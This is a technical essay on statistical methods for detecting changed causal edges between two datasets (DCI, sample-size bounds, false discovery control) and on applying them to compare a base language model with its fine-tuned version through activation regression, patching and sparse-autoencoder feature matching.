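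The corrected condition is still very strict. If all variables have variance 1, every correlation in both datasets must be below 1/(2d), which is 0.1 when d is 5. Variant 1 fails the condition, with K at 1.87 and the limit at 0.02. Even ignoring the condition, the constants in the 2019 proof would require more than 200 million observations per dataset for variant 1. The bound describes how the required sample size grows, but power calculations or simulations are better for planning a study.

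Ghoshal and Honorio also proved a lower bound, which applies to every method. If each dataset has

$$n \le \frac{d'}{2}\log\frac{p}{2d'} - \frac{2}{p}\log 2$$

observations, then for some pair of models the method gets the difference graph wrong at least half the time. Here d′ is the largest number of parents any variable has *in the difference graph*, which is a different quantity from d. The bound assumes linear Gaussian models with a shared order.

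The proof is a counting argument. Half the variables each affect all of the other half in dataset 1, and in dataset 2 each affected variable loses d′ of its causes. There are so many ways to choose the lost causes that a small sample can't contain enough information to identify them. (In the printed construction, the remaining weights also grow slightly, so by the wider definition every edge changes. Keeping those weights fixed repairs the proof without altering the bound.)

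With 100 variables and d′ = 5, the lower bound rules out success with 5 or fewer observations, while the power calculations above require hundreds. The lower bound is so low partly because it contains no term for the size of the change. Both the upper and lower bounds grow with log p, which is the sense in which Ghoshal and Honorio call their method optimal, but they differ in every other respect. In the example where one of a variable's 20 incoming weights changes, d′ is 1 but d is 41, so the factor d² is 1,681.

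For learning a single graph, Ghoshal and Honorio (2017) had proved an upper bound of

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{d^8}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{p}{\sqrt{\delta}}\right),$$

where d is now the largest number of neighbours and ε is the allowed error in each weight. This bound assumes sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution or rarer. For noise with heavier tails, the logarithm becomes a power of p. If only the first eight moments are finite, for example, the bound grows in proportion to p. Measurements with many extreme values may therefore need far more data than the logarithm suggests.

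Both bounds grow with log p, so any advantage of direct estimation must come from d. Ignoring constants, the bound for the difference is lower when the precision difference has fewer non-zero entries than the fourth power of the largest number of neighbours. That limit is 10,000 entries when the largest number of neighbours is 10, but only 81 when it is 3. The bounds therefore favour direct estimation for dense graphs with few changes, as the test counts did for DCI.

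Ghoshal and colleagues go further and state that, if the incoherence condition holds, their method needs strictly fewer samples than learning two graphs. But they compare two upper bounds, and a different method of learning the two graphs might need fewer samples than the bound they use.

Their claims about DCI are weaker still. The 2019 version includes an example in which DCI needs a number of observations proportional to p, although no variable has more than one parent in the difference graph. But the changes in this example involve every variable, so their own d is at least p and their upper bound grows as p² log p, which is worse than DCI's requirement. The revised version lists an advantage over DCI among the results it shows, but later calls it only a belief, because nobody has proved a comparable bound for DCI.

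Ghoshal and Honorio also checked the growth rate in simulations with p = 5, 10 and 15 variables. They set the number of observations to a multiple of (d′)² log p, where d′ is the largest number of neighbours in the difference graph, and reported that the errors fit the theory. This is weak evidence that the number of observations needed grows with log p, since log p only rises from 1.6 to 2.7 over that range. The simulations also used d′ where the theorem has d.

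### Controlling the share of false edges

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of reporting even one false edge. When the result is a list of candidates for follow-up experiments, analysts often prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those reported.

To do this for DCI, the analyst needs one p-value per pair. The largest p-value from all the tests on that pair works because DCI requires every test to reject, which already limits false positives to the significance level if the search includes the right regression. The analyst also chooses a target rate q. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and reports the first k pairs.

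The number m has to count all pairs, not just the candidate edges. If a first look at the data reduced 4,950 pairs to 50 candidates, those 50 were selected because they looked different, either by chance or because they changed. Setting m to 50 would ignore this selection and let in far too many false edges.

The tests in one search are also dependent, because they use the same observations. When C is regressed on A and B in variant 1, the two estimated coefficients have a correlation of −0.62, so if chance makes one too large, the other tends to be too small. Tests on the same pair with different conditioning sets are even more dependent. In PC, a wrong deletion can also prevent the one test that would have removed a false edge, in which case the largest p-value for that pair is not reliable.

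Benjamini–Hochberg has a proof for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but not for every pattern of correlations. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 9 for 4,950 pairs. Suppose 10 of these pairs changed, each change is as easy to detect as the one in variant 1, and each pair needs one test. The observations per dataset for 80% power are then:

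| Correction | Limits | Observations per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None, 5% level | the false-positive rate of each test | 161 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | the share of false edges, under limited dependence | about 430 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, q = 10% | the share of false edges, under any dependence | about 540 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | the chance of any false edge, under any dependence | 566 |

Without a correction, the list would contain about 247 false edges. When so few edges have changed, a correction that is valid under every kind of dependence needs almost as much data as Bonferroni, so the analyst may as well use Bonferroni.

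### What the significance level does in each method

PC keeps an edge in one dataset's graph when a test rejects its null hypothesis, whereas DCI keeps a *changed* edge. Tests reject less often when there is too little data, so PC tends to find too few edges in each dataset, while DCI tends to find that nothing changed.

The difference matters most when one dataset is small. Suppose A affects C with weight 0.4 in both datasets, and there are 1,000 healthy samples but only 40 diseased ones. PC would almost always find the edge in the healthy samples but would miss it in the diseased ones about 55% of the time, and subtracting the graphs would wrongly suggest that the effect had disappeared. DCI's test of the same coefficient would report a false change only about 5% of the time. A stricter significance level would make false changes more common with subtraction but rarer with DCI.

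The significance level also has opposite effects in DCI's two stages, because a rejection keeps an edge in the first stage but prevents an orientation in the second. In variant 1 with 200 observations per dataset, lowering the level from 5% to 0.1% would reduce the power of the forward test of A – C given B from 88% to 43%. It would also increase, from 46% to 89%, the chance of wrongly accepting that C has the same variance in both datasets, and DCI could then direct the edge backwards.

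An analyst should therefore use a strict significance level for finding edges and a lenient one for orienting them. With an orientation level of 20%, the chance of wrongly accepting equal variances falls to about 22%. DCI will more often reject equality when the variances really are equal and leave an edge undirected, but this does less harm than a wrong arrowhead.

Wang and colleagues used a 5% level in their simulations with changed noise variances, after comparing levels on simulated pairs of datasets whose true difference they knew. An analyst with real data can make a similar comparison by simulating pairs with the same sample sizes as the real data and plausible weights. Stability selection is another way to choose the level.

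Almost every coefficient differs slightly between two real datasets, so at a fixed significance level DCI will report almost every edge as changed if the samples are large enough. This can happen with the millions of tokens available from a language model. For samples this large, the analyst should decide in advance how large a change matters and test whether the difference exceeds that size, rather than whether it is zero.

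## Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

When the two datasets come from a language model before and after fine-tuning, the observations are activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads text. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, after the diff, the list of changed lines that programmers review when they update software. *Model diffing*, a page on the forum LessWrong, credits Anthropic's interpretability team with popularising the term.

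No published study appears to run DCI, LDiffPC, iSCAN or a similar method on the activations of two models, so the regression procedure below is a proposal. Researchers who compare models usually measure edges by intervention instead, changing an activation inside the network and recording the effect on the output.

### Choosing variables and prompts

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. The residual stream is the running total of all earlier outputs. Each head and MLP takes it as input and adds its own output to it.

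Attention heads are the simplest choice of variable because there are few of them (144 in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model) and fine-tuning normally keeps the architecture, so each head in the base model has a counterpart in the fine-tuned one. But a head outputs a long vector, and the regression methods need a single number. The analyst could use the vector's component along a chosen direction, such as the one that favours one answer over another, as long as the direction is the same in both models.

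A neuron's activation is already a single number, but there are far more neurons than heads. In an analysis in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), keeping only the 1,000 most important neurons still left up to 500,000 candidate edges per example. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features are easier to interpret than neurons, but those in two separately trained dictionaries don't automatically correspond, so the analyst has to match them or train one dictionary on both models, as *Delta-Crosscoder* does. The dictionary can then cause apparent changes that don't come from the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares graphs before and after edits to a model's factual knowledge, separates these from changes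 in the model by varying the model and the lens used to read it one at a time.

Both models should read the same texts, in a format that both can handle. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied how often models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In chat format, tuning seemed to make models more likely to give in to the hint in four of the six pairs of base and tuned models tested. But four of the six base models could barely answer any questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both versions can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four pairs that had shown it.

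Keeping only the prompts that each model handles well can also create differences. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports two circuits (sets of important edges) for each model, one found on the prompts retained for that model and one on the 3,076 prompts retained for all four models. For three of the models, the two circuits shared just over 83% of their combined edges. So up to about a sixth of the edges can differ in the same model because of the choice of prompts.

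The regressions should exclude the first token of each text. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that, in a fine-tuned Qwen model, the average difference from the base model was similar at most positions but clearly different at the first. The first token also had very large activations, probably because attention heads direct spare attention to it, and a few such extreme values can dominate a regression.

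### A regression procedure with a known order

Once the analyst has chosen variables and prompts, the comparison could go as follows:

1. Run both models on the same texts and record every variable at every token after the first.
2. List the edges that the architecture allows. A later layer cannot affect an earlier one, heads in the same layer cannot affect each other, and a later token cannot affect an earlier one.
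3. Regress each variable on the earlier variables that could affect it, once per model.
4. Report a coefficient as changed only if the difference exceeds a minimum size chosen in advance.
5. Test the reported edges by intervention.

With thousands of earlier variables, step 3 needs a selection stage. The analyst can select predictors with the lasso in each model, then refit both regressions without the penalty, using all predictors selected in either model, as with two PC graphs. New texts are easy to get, so the refit can use fresh data.

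The architecture guarantees the shared order that DCI has to assume, so there is no need to search over conditioning sets, run backward regressions or orient edges afterwards. But an arrow in this graph follows the order of computation, not the order of events in the world. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a path in GPT-2 small from a feature for eating food to a later feature for hunger and thirst.

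CircuitLasso is the closest method to the proposed procedure, but it is applied to one model at a time. It regresses each component on those computed before it, with a lasso penalty. It was tested on 17 tasks in small transformers whose true circuits are known. On average, CircuitLasso's graph needed 3.16 edge corrections to match the true circuit, compared with 2.98 for the best intervention-based method tested, and the method took 16 seconds instead of 49. This is encouraging for estimating each model's graph. But 81% of CircuitLasso's errors were missed edges, and an edge missed in only one model would look like a difference between the two. It is therefore safer to refit both models on the union of their edges than to subtract one graph from the other.

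Samples are also easy to get. If the predictor and noise variances are equal, about 39,000 independent samples per model are enough to detect a coefficient change of 0.02 with 80% power. Few biological studies have that many, but 80 texts of 500 tokens contain 40,000 tokens, although these are not independent.

Running both models on the same texts reduces the number further. Much of what makes a token unusual in one model also makes it unusual in the other, so the errors in the two estimated coefficients partly cancel. If the predictor has correlation $r_x$ between the models and the residual has correlation $r_e$, the variance of the difference between the coefficients shrinks by a factor of roughly

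$$1 - r_x r_e.$$

With both correlations at 0.95, the factor is about 0.10, so about 3,800 samples are enough where 39,000 would otherwise be needed. DCI's F-test doesn't benefit from this, because it treats the datasets as independent and so overestimates the variance. The analyst can instead resample the texts at random, keep each text's activations from both models together, and recompute the difference each time.

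### Where regression inside a network goes wrong

Activations have no independent noise, because the text and the weights fully determine them. All the variation in the data therefore comes from the texts, and the text is a common cause of every variable. This would not be a problem if the analyst recorded every input to each component, because the text could then affect the component only through recorded variables. In practice the analyst records only a small part of these inputs, and the rest act as a hidden common cause.

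In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues' method linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". They consider the link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. They also stress that the residual in such a regression is the error of a linear approximation rather than noise, and that causal sufficiency holds only approximately. Comparing two models on the same texts removes some of this bias, because a spurious coefficient is often the same in both. The bias doesn't cancel if fine-tuning changed one of the unrecorded components.

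The linear approximation can create false changes even without hidden variables. Suppose a component outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, regressing the output on the input gives a coefficient of 0.50. If an upstream change from fine-tuning raises the input's mean to 0.5, the coefficient becomes 0.69, although the component has not changed. The nearly constant shifts reported in *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* could have this effect.

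An analyst can check for this problem by recording the inputs that a component receives in one model and feeding them to both versions of the component, a test that is rarely possible in biology. If the outputs are the same, the component's mechanism did not change on those inputs, even if the regression suggests it did.

Many variables inside a network are also nearly redundant. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream's values at neighbouring layers are almost copies. In the running example, if the noise variance of B were 0.01 instead of 1, B would be nearly a copy of 0.8A, and detecting the new edge A → C in variant 1 would take about 6,400 observations per dataset instead of 161.

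If B had no noise, PC would fail even with perfect tests. A and C would be independent given B, and B and C would be independent given A, so PC would delete the edges linking C to A and B, leaving C unconnected. Regressing C on both A and B would also give no unique solution. It is therefore better to use what each head or MLP adds to the residual stream than the stream's running total, and to merge or drop variables that still nearly duplicate each other.

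Tokens from the same text are not independent samples either. A text about cooking produces hundreds of tokens with similar activations. Suppose each text has m tokens, and the products of predictor and residual, which determine the error in a coefficient, have correlation ρ between tokens of the same text. The number of independent samples that N tokens are worth is then about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

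With 500 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is about 26. Matching 39,000 independent samples then takes about a million tokens, or 2,000 texts. An analyst who treated these tokens as independent would compute standard errors five times too small. If nothing had changed, a test at the 5% level would then report a change about 70% of the time. Resampling whole texts instead of tokens fixes this.

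Step 4 requires a minimum size because a million independent samples per model are enough to detect a coefficient change as small as 0.004. With a minimum of 0.02, for example, the analyst reports an edge only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies above 0.02 or below −0.02. A true change of 0.05 would pass this test 80% of the time with about 17,000 independent samples per model. As before, any rescaling of a variable should use the same constant in both datasets, such as the variable's standard deviation in the base model.

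### Edges measured by intervention

Activation patching avoids confounding by the text because the researcher sets an activation instead of observing it. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, which differs in a detail that changes the answer. They rerun the clean prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run, and measure how much the output changes. To test a single edge from i to j, they replace only what j receives from i.

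The resulting score combines how much i differs between the two prompts, how strongly i affects j, and how strongly j affects the output, so it is not the same as the edge's weight. In the running example, C is the output and the corrupted prompt changes A by one unit. The scores below are absolute changes in C.

| Edge | Weight in dataset 1 | Weight in variant 3 | Patching score in dataset 1 | Patching score in variant 3 |
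|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| B → C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Both scores rise by the same amount, although only B → C changed. An analyst who compared patching scores would report a false change in A → B, because A → B affects the output through B → C. To measure the weight itself, the analyst can record the patch's effect at j instead of at the output. This gives 0.8 for A → B in both datasets and correctly detects the change in B → C.

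Variant 2 shows why it helps to patch edges rather than whole components. Replacing A's entire output in dataset 2 leaves C unchanged because A's two effects on C cancel, but patching each edge separately reveals both effects.

Patching every edge is slow because each one needs its own run of the model. Even GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate all the scores at once. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, according to *MINAR* (2026). EAP multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the output measure. The result is exact in a linear model but only approximate in a real network.

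The approximation fails badly for a saturated component, one that is already so active that a small change to its input has no effect. Its gradient is close to zero even if removing it would change the answer (*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) discusses this case). A variant called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over m points between the two runs:

$$\text{score}(e) = \left|\,(e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{T}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L \,\right|.$$

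Here e is the activation that passes along the edge, e_k is its value at the k-th point, and L is the output measure. Five points are a common choice.

The approximation can work better in one model than in the other, so part of any difference between two EAP circuits may come from the method. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's numerical answer towards it. The paper measured how well the top-ranked edges reproduced this effect, on a scale where 1 is best. When that number was low, EAP scored 0.94 in the base Qwen model and 0.86 in its instruction-tuned version. The corresponding scores for Llama were 0.96 and 0.84. EAP-IG stayed above 0.91 in all four cases.

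### Subtracting one circuit from another

Researchers usually compare two models by keeping the highest-scoring edges or components in each and checking which appear in both. This is separate estimation with patching scores in place of independence tests, and edges that score close to the cut-off cause the same kind of false difference.

Early studies compared components rather than edges. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters the capabilities a model learned in pretraining. Its controlled experiments included transformers compiled from known programs. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by comparing Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. The models read which object was in each of seven boxes,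 then had to name the contents of one box.

Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model. They kept those heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. The circuit retained 97% of the accuracy of a model tuned on conversations, and 88–89% of the accuracy of two models tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of heads retained almost none. But when they searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72.

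Subtracting one list of heads from the other would therefore suggest that fine-tuning added about 100 heads, while the first test suggests that it left the mechanism mostly in place. Both can be true, because each new head may contribute little. Prakash and colleagues also kept every MLP in the circuit, so their comparison could not detect changes in which MLPs matter.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies used tasks the base model could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that it initially did poorly on. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300, for example, from 18% to about 80%. At each of several stages, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit of the top 5% of edges. In the three tasks they highlight, edges changed two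 to three times as much as components did, relative to the size of the initial circuit. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly rewires existing components.

The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. Suppose a component has ten edges in the circuit and each drops out by chance with probability 0.3. Three edges disappear on average, but the component almost never does. Random errors in the scores would therefore also make edges change more than components. To show that fine-tuning causes the difference, one would need to compare the ratio with that from repeated searches in an unchanged model. Wang, Hu and colleagues repeated the search on altered prompts to test how stable the circuits are, but didn't use the results as a baseline for this ratio.

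They have better evidence that the edge changes carry some information about which layers matter for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model again with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, and gave larger matrices to the five layers where edges had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. Accuracy on number sequences rose from 81.7% to 92.2% by the same comparison, but the gain on multiplication and division was only half a percentage point. The changed edges were concentrated in the middle layers, so a comparison with other middle layers would have been a stricter test.

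In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three base models and their instruction-tuned versions prompts containing false facts, such as a footballer playing basketball. When the false fact was a single short sentence, the base models followed it 65–87% of the time and the tuned ones 22–37%. To see whether tuning had rewired the models or only changed the strength of existing parts, they measured the Jaccard overlap between each pair's lists of heads and edges, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.60–0.82 for heads and 0.39–0.61 for the top 50 edges, and they concluded that tuning had mostly changed strengths.

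Their interventions support this conclusion for heads. Suppressing or amplifying the selected heads changed the models' behaviour in the predicted direction in all 36 tests, while suppressing random heads had almost no effect. The conclusion about edges is less secure. Pandere and colleagues classed the wiring as preserved if the overlap exceeded 0.6, and only the Llama pair passed, at 0.61. Its two circuits had 50 edges each and shared 38. If they had shared 37, the overlap would have been 0.59 and the Llama pair would have failed too.

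An overlap between circuits also needs a baseline from a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides one by comparing circuits for variants of the same task, such as differently worded prompts. Owusu and colleagues provide another by comparing circuits for low and high irrelevant numbers.

| Comparison | Edges kept | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
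| Base and instruction-tuned, false facts (Pandere and colleagues) | top 50 | 0.39 (Qwen), 0.54 (Gemma), 0.61 (Llama) |
| Base and instruction-tuned, irrelevant numbers (Owusu and colleagues) | top 5% | 0.64–0.66 |
| One model, low and high irrelevant numbers (Owusu and colleagues) | top 5% | 0.66–0.71 |
| One model, variants of the same task (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery*) | top 5% | 0.30–0.66 on average |

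Instruction tuning changed the top edges only slightly more than switching from a low number to a high one did. The overlaps between base and tuned models are all within or near the range that rewording a task produces in a single model. The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different tasks and cut-offs, but they give little reason to attribute every edge found in only one circuit to fine-tuning.

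Pandere and colleagues showed that the overlap between the two circuits' heads was far higher than for random sets of heads, which rules out that the circuits are unrelated. But to find changed edges, we need to know whether the two circuits overlap less than circuits from two searches in the same model would.

Owusu and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found in one model works in another. Circuits transferred well between low and high numbers within a model, but small circuits transferred less reliably between the base and tuned versions. This weaker transfer is better evidence of a real change than the overlap is, because an edge that barely misses the cut-off has little effect on how well the circuit works.

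### Moving parts from one model to the other

Researchers can also compare two models without finding a circuit in either. They copy part of one model into the other and measure how much of the difference in behaviour transfers with it. Among interventions, this is the closest to direct estimation. It works because the two models have the same architecture and, after ordinary fine-tuning, often still represent information in compatible ways.

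Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran the base model and a fine-tuned version on the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of some of the base model's attention heads with those of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. The base model, Llama-7B, solved 66% of the box problems, and the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic solved 82%. When they replaced only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name, the base model did as well as the fine-tuned ones.

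This doesn't show that fine-tuning changed those heads, because a head's output also reflects every change upstream of it. In the running example, suppose A → B changed and B → C did not. Copying the value of C from dataset 2 into dataset 1 would reproduce the whole difference in C, although C's equation is the same in both. Finding the changed mechanism requires copying weights instead of activations.

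Gupta and colleagues tested the heads that make models give in to hints. From the base model into the tuned model, they copied the weights that determine what these heads look for and what they write to the residual stream. The tuned model gave in about as often as before, so those weights do not explain why the two models give in at different rates. To check that copying weights can change this behaviour, they copied the early layers of a tuned model into its base model, which then gave in more often.

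Hints had a stronger effect after the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, than just before it in 12 of 13 tests. Gupta and colleagues ran the two versions of a model on the same prompt and swapped their attention patterns in six middle layers. These patterns determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one. In both model families they tested, the swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other version's level.

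The result failed a control test that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance, because some random sets of six layers in one model, Tulu-3-8B, moved 63–74% of the difference. All of those sets included layer 17, which contains one of the most important heads for this behaviour. They then drew 20 new sets for each model, excluding this layer and the others already implicated, and none moved as much as 30%. The difference therefore acts through attention in particular layers, but swapping six whole layers cannot show which edges inside them changed.

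## Matching features that have no stable identity

A changed edge from i to j makes sense only if i and j are the same variables in both datasets. Gene 12 is the same gene in tumour and normal tissue, and an attention head keeps its place in the network during fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoder features have no fixed identity, because another training run on the same activations can produce different features. Matching the features of two autoencoders wrongly makes edges appear to change even when the underlying models are identical.

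A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes how active each feature is on a token. Its decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Two features can therefore differ in scale, direction, or the tokens on which they are active.

### How a mismatch creates changed edges

Suppose dataset 2 has the same mechanisms as dataset 1, but the second dictionary records C at twice the scale. The equation for C becomes C = 1.0B + noise, with a noise variance of 4. DCI would report B → C as the only changed edge. No test on A, B and C can detect this error, because a real change in both the weight and the noise would produce the same data. Variables that C affects can provide evidence of the rescaling, since doubling C's scale doubles every weight into C and halves every weight out of it.

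The standard training recipe removes this freedom by giving every decoder direction length 1, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The two models can still differ in overall scale. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found larger activations in a chat model than in its base model, even for concepts the two share. Dividing each model's activations by its own constant fixes this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) chooses the constants so that both models have the same median vector length. Standardising each feature separately would bring back the false changes described for DCI.

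Splitting a feature does more damage. Suppose half the tokens are prose and half are code, and the second dictionary replaces B with two features, one for each kind of token. Each feature equals B on its own kind and is zero on the other. If the analyst matches B to the prose feature and ignores the code feature, A → B falls from 0.8 to 0.4, B → C falls from 0.5 to 0.38, and A → C appears at 0.25. If neither feature resembles B enough to count as a match, A → B and B → C disappear and four new edges appear.

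Features can also rotate. Suppose the layer containing B also has a variable D, which is independent of the other variables and has no effect on C. Two directions still span the same plane after being rotated within that plane, so a second dictionary may describe B and D by two rotated features. The table shows the weights after the analyst matches the rotated features to B and D.

| Cosine between matched directions | A → B | A → D | B → C | D → C |
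|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no rotation) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | −0.25 | 0.48 | −0.16 |
| 0.71 (45 degrees) | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.35 | −0.35 |

All four edges change even though nothing in the model did. Researchers often accept a match at a cosine of 0.7, a threshold that even the last row passes. The previous section suggested ignoring changes smaller than 0.02, but even at a cosine of 0.999, both new edges exceed that minimum. In a real layer, a rotation can mix a feature with dozens of others, which turns each true edge into dozens of weak ones.

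### How far two training runs agree

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

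By this criterion, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation is no evidence that a feature will reappear in another dictionary.

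A smaller share of edges than features can be compared, because an edge needs a match at both ends. If the two ends matched independently, 42% agreement on features would leave 18% of edges comparable, and 30% agreement would leave 9%. The real share may be somewhat higher, since frequently active features tend to be more reproducible and may also have more of the detectable edges.

Other measurements show higher reproducibility, partly because they use looser criteria. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing whenever another run contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. More training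 reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8%.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025; not the Song of COAST) reports an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features on Pythia-160M. This doesn't mean that 80% of features are shared. The average was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. The weak matching of rare features is a serious problem for model comparison, because narrow fine-tuning may act mainly through features that are rare in ordinary text.

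The studies differ on which type of autoencoder is the most stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues got the best results from TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest activations on each token. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty on the total size of the activations, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two at similar sparsity, 81% of features were stable with L1 and 52% with TopK, but the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK). The models, training lengths and measures all differed between studies, so an analyst should measure agreement in their own setting rather than assume that one architecture will be more stable.

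That measurement is needed even when reconstruction is good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, but only 2% of features passed a strict matching test. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, the average cosine similarity between matched features from different autoencoder seeds was only about 0.35.

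### When theory guarantees the same features

Sparsity does determine the features under some conditions, according to a theorem that Song, Muhamed and colleagues adapt from dictionary learning. It applies when every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k features and no vector can be written as such a sum in two ways (the spark condition). With enough varied data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and reconstruct the data perfectly have the same features, apart from their order and scale.

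In a synthetic test with 16 features, 3 of them active at a time, TopK recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. But the theorem requires k times the square of the number of ways to choose the k active features, which is about 10³⁶³ examples for 16,384 features with 64 active. Real dictionaries also leave some variance unexplained, as the 89% above shows. The theorem explains why sparsity can help, but it does not guarantee that two language-model dictionaries will match.

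The spark condition also fails whenever three or more features lie in the same plane, because different combinations of them then give the same vector. Gerasimov and colleagues built such a case with 80 ordinary features and 20 that shared one plane. Across seeds, the ordinary features reappeared almost perfectly, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The dictionaries recovered the plane but with different directions within it, as in the rotation example. This shows that rotation can cause the instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

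Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result for a dictionary trained on a fraction of the data. Its features converge to those of the full-data dictionary if both runs use the same objective, the training loss converges to its expected value, the optimiser finds the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of its features. More data helps the training loss converge but cannot make the best solution unique.

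### Matching two separate dictionaries

The simplest remedy is to pair features by the similarity of their decoder directions. This assumes that features with similar directions do the same thing, but they may be active on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested the assumption on networks that process images. Li removed a feature from the network's activations, separately removed the matching feature found in another seed's dictionary, and compared the two changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change caused by removing the original feature.

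Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 failed. Feature splitting explains few of the failures. Among pairs with weaker cosines, a weighted combination of the second dictionary's features almost never reproduced the effect either.

Li also found a cheap way to predict which pairs pass. If c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the two features' activations over all tokens, and r the ratio of their sizes, then the relative squared error at the layer itself is

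$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

A rule that accepted pairs when this error was at most 0.25 made wrong predictions for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added the rule after seeing the main results, but it also did well on a second sample of features. The rule rejects some pairs that look similar. For example, two features of equal size with a direction cosine of 0.95 and an activation cosine of 0.9 have an error of 0.29, so the pair fails. Even so, a limit of 0.25 is lenient for comparing edges, as the rotation table shows.

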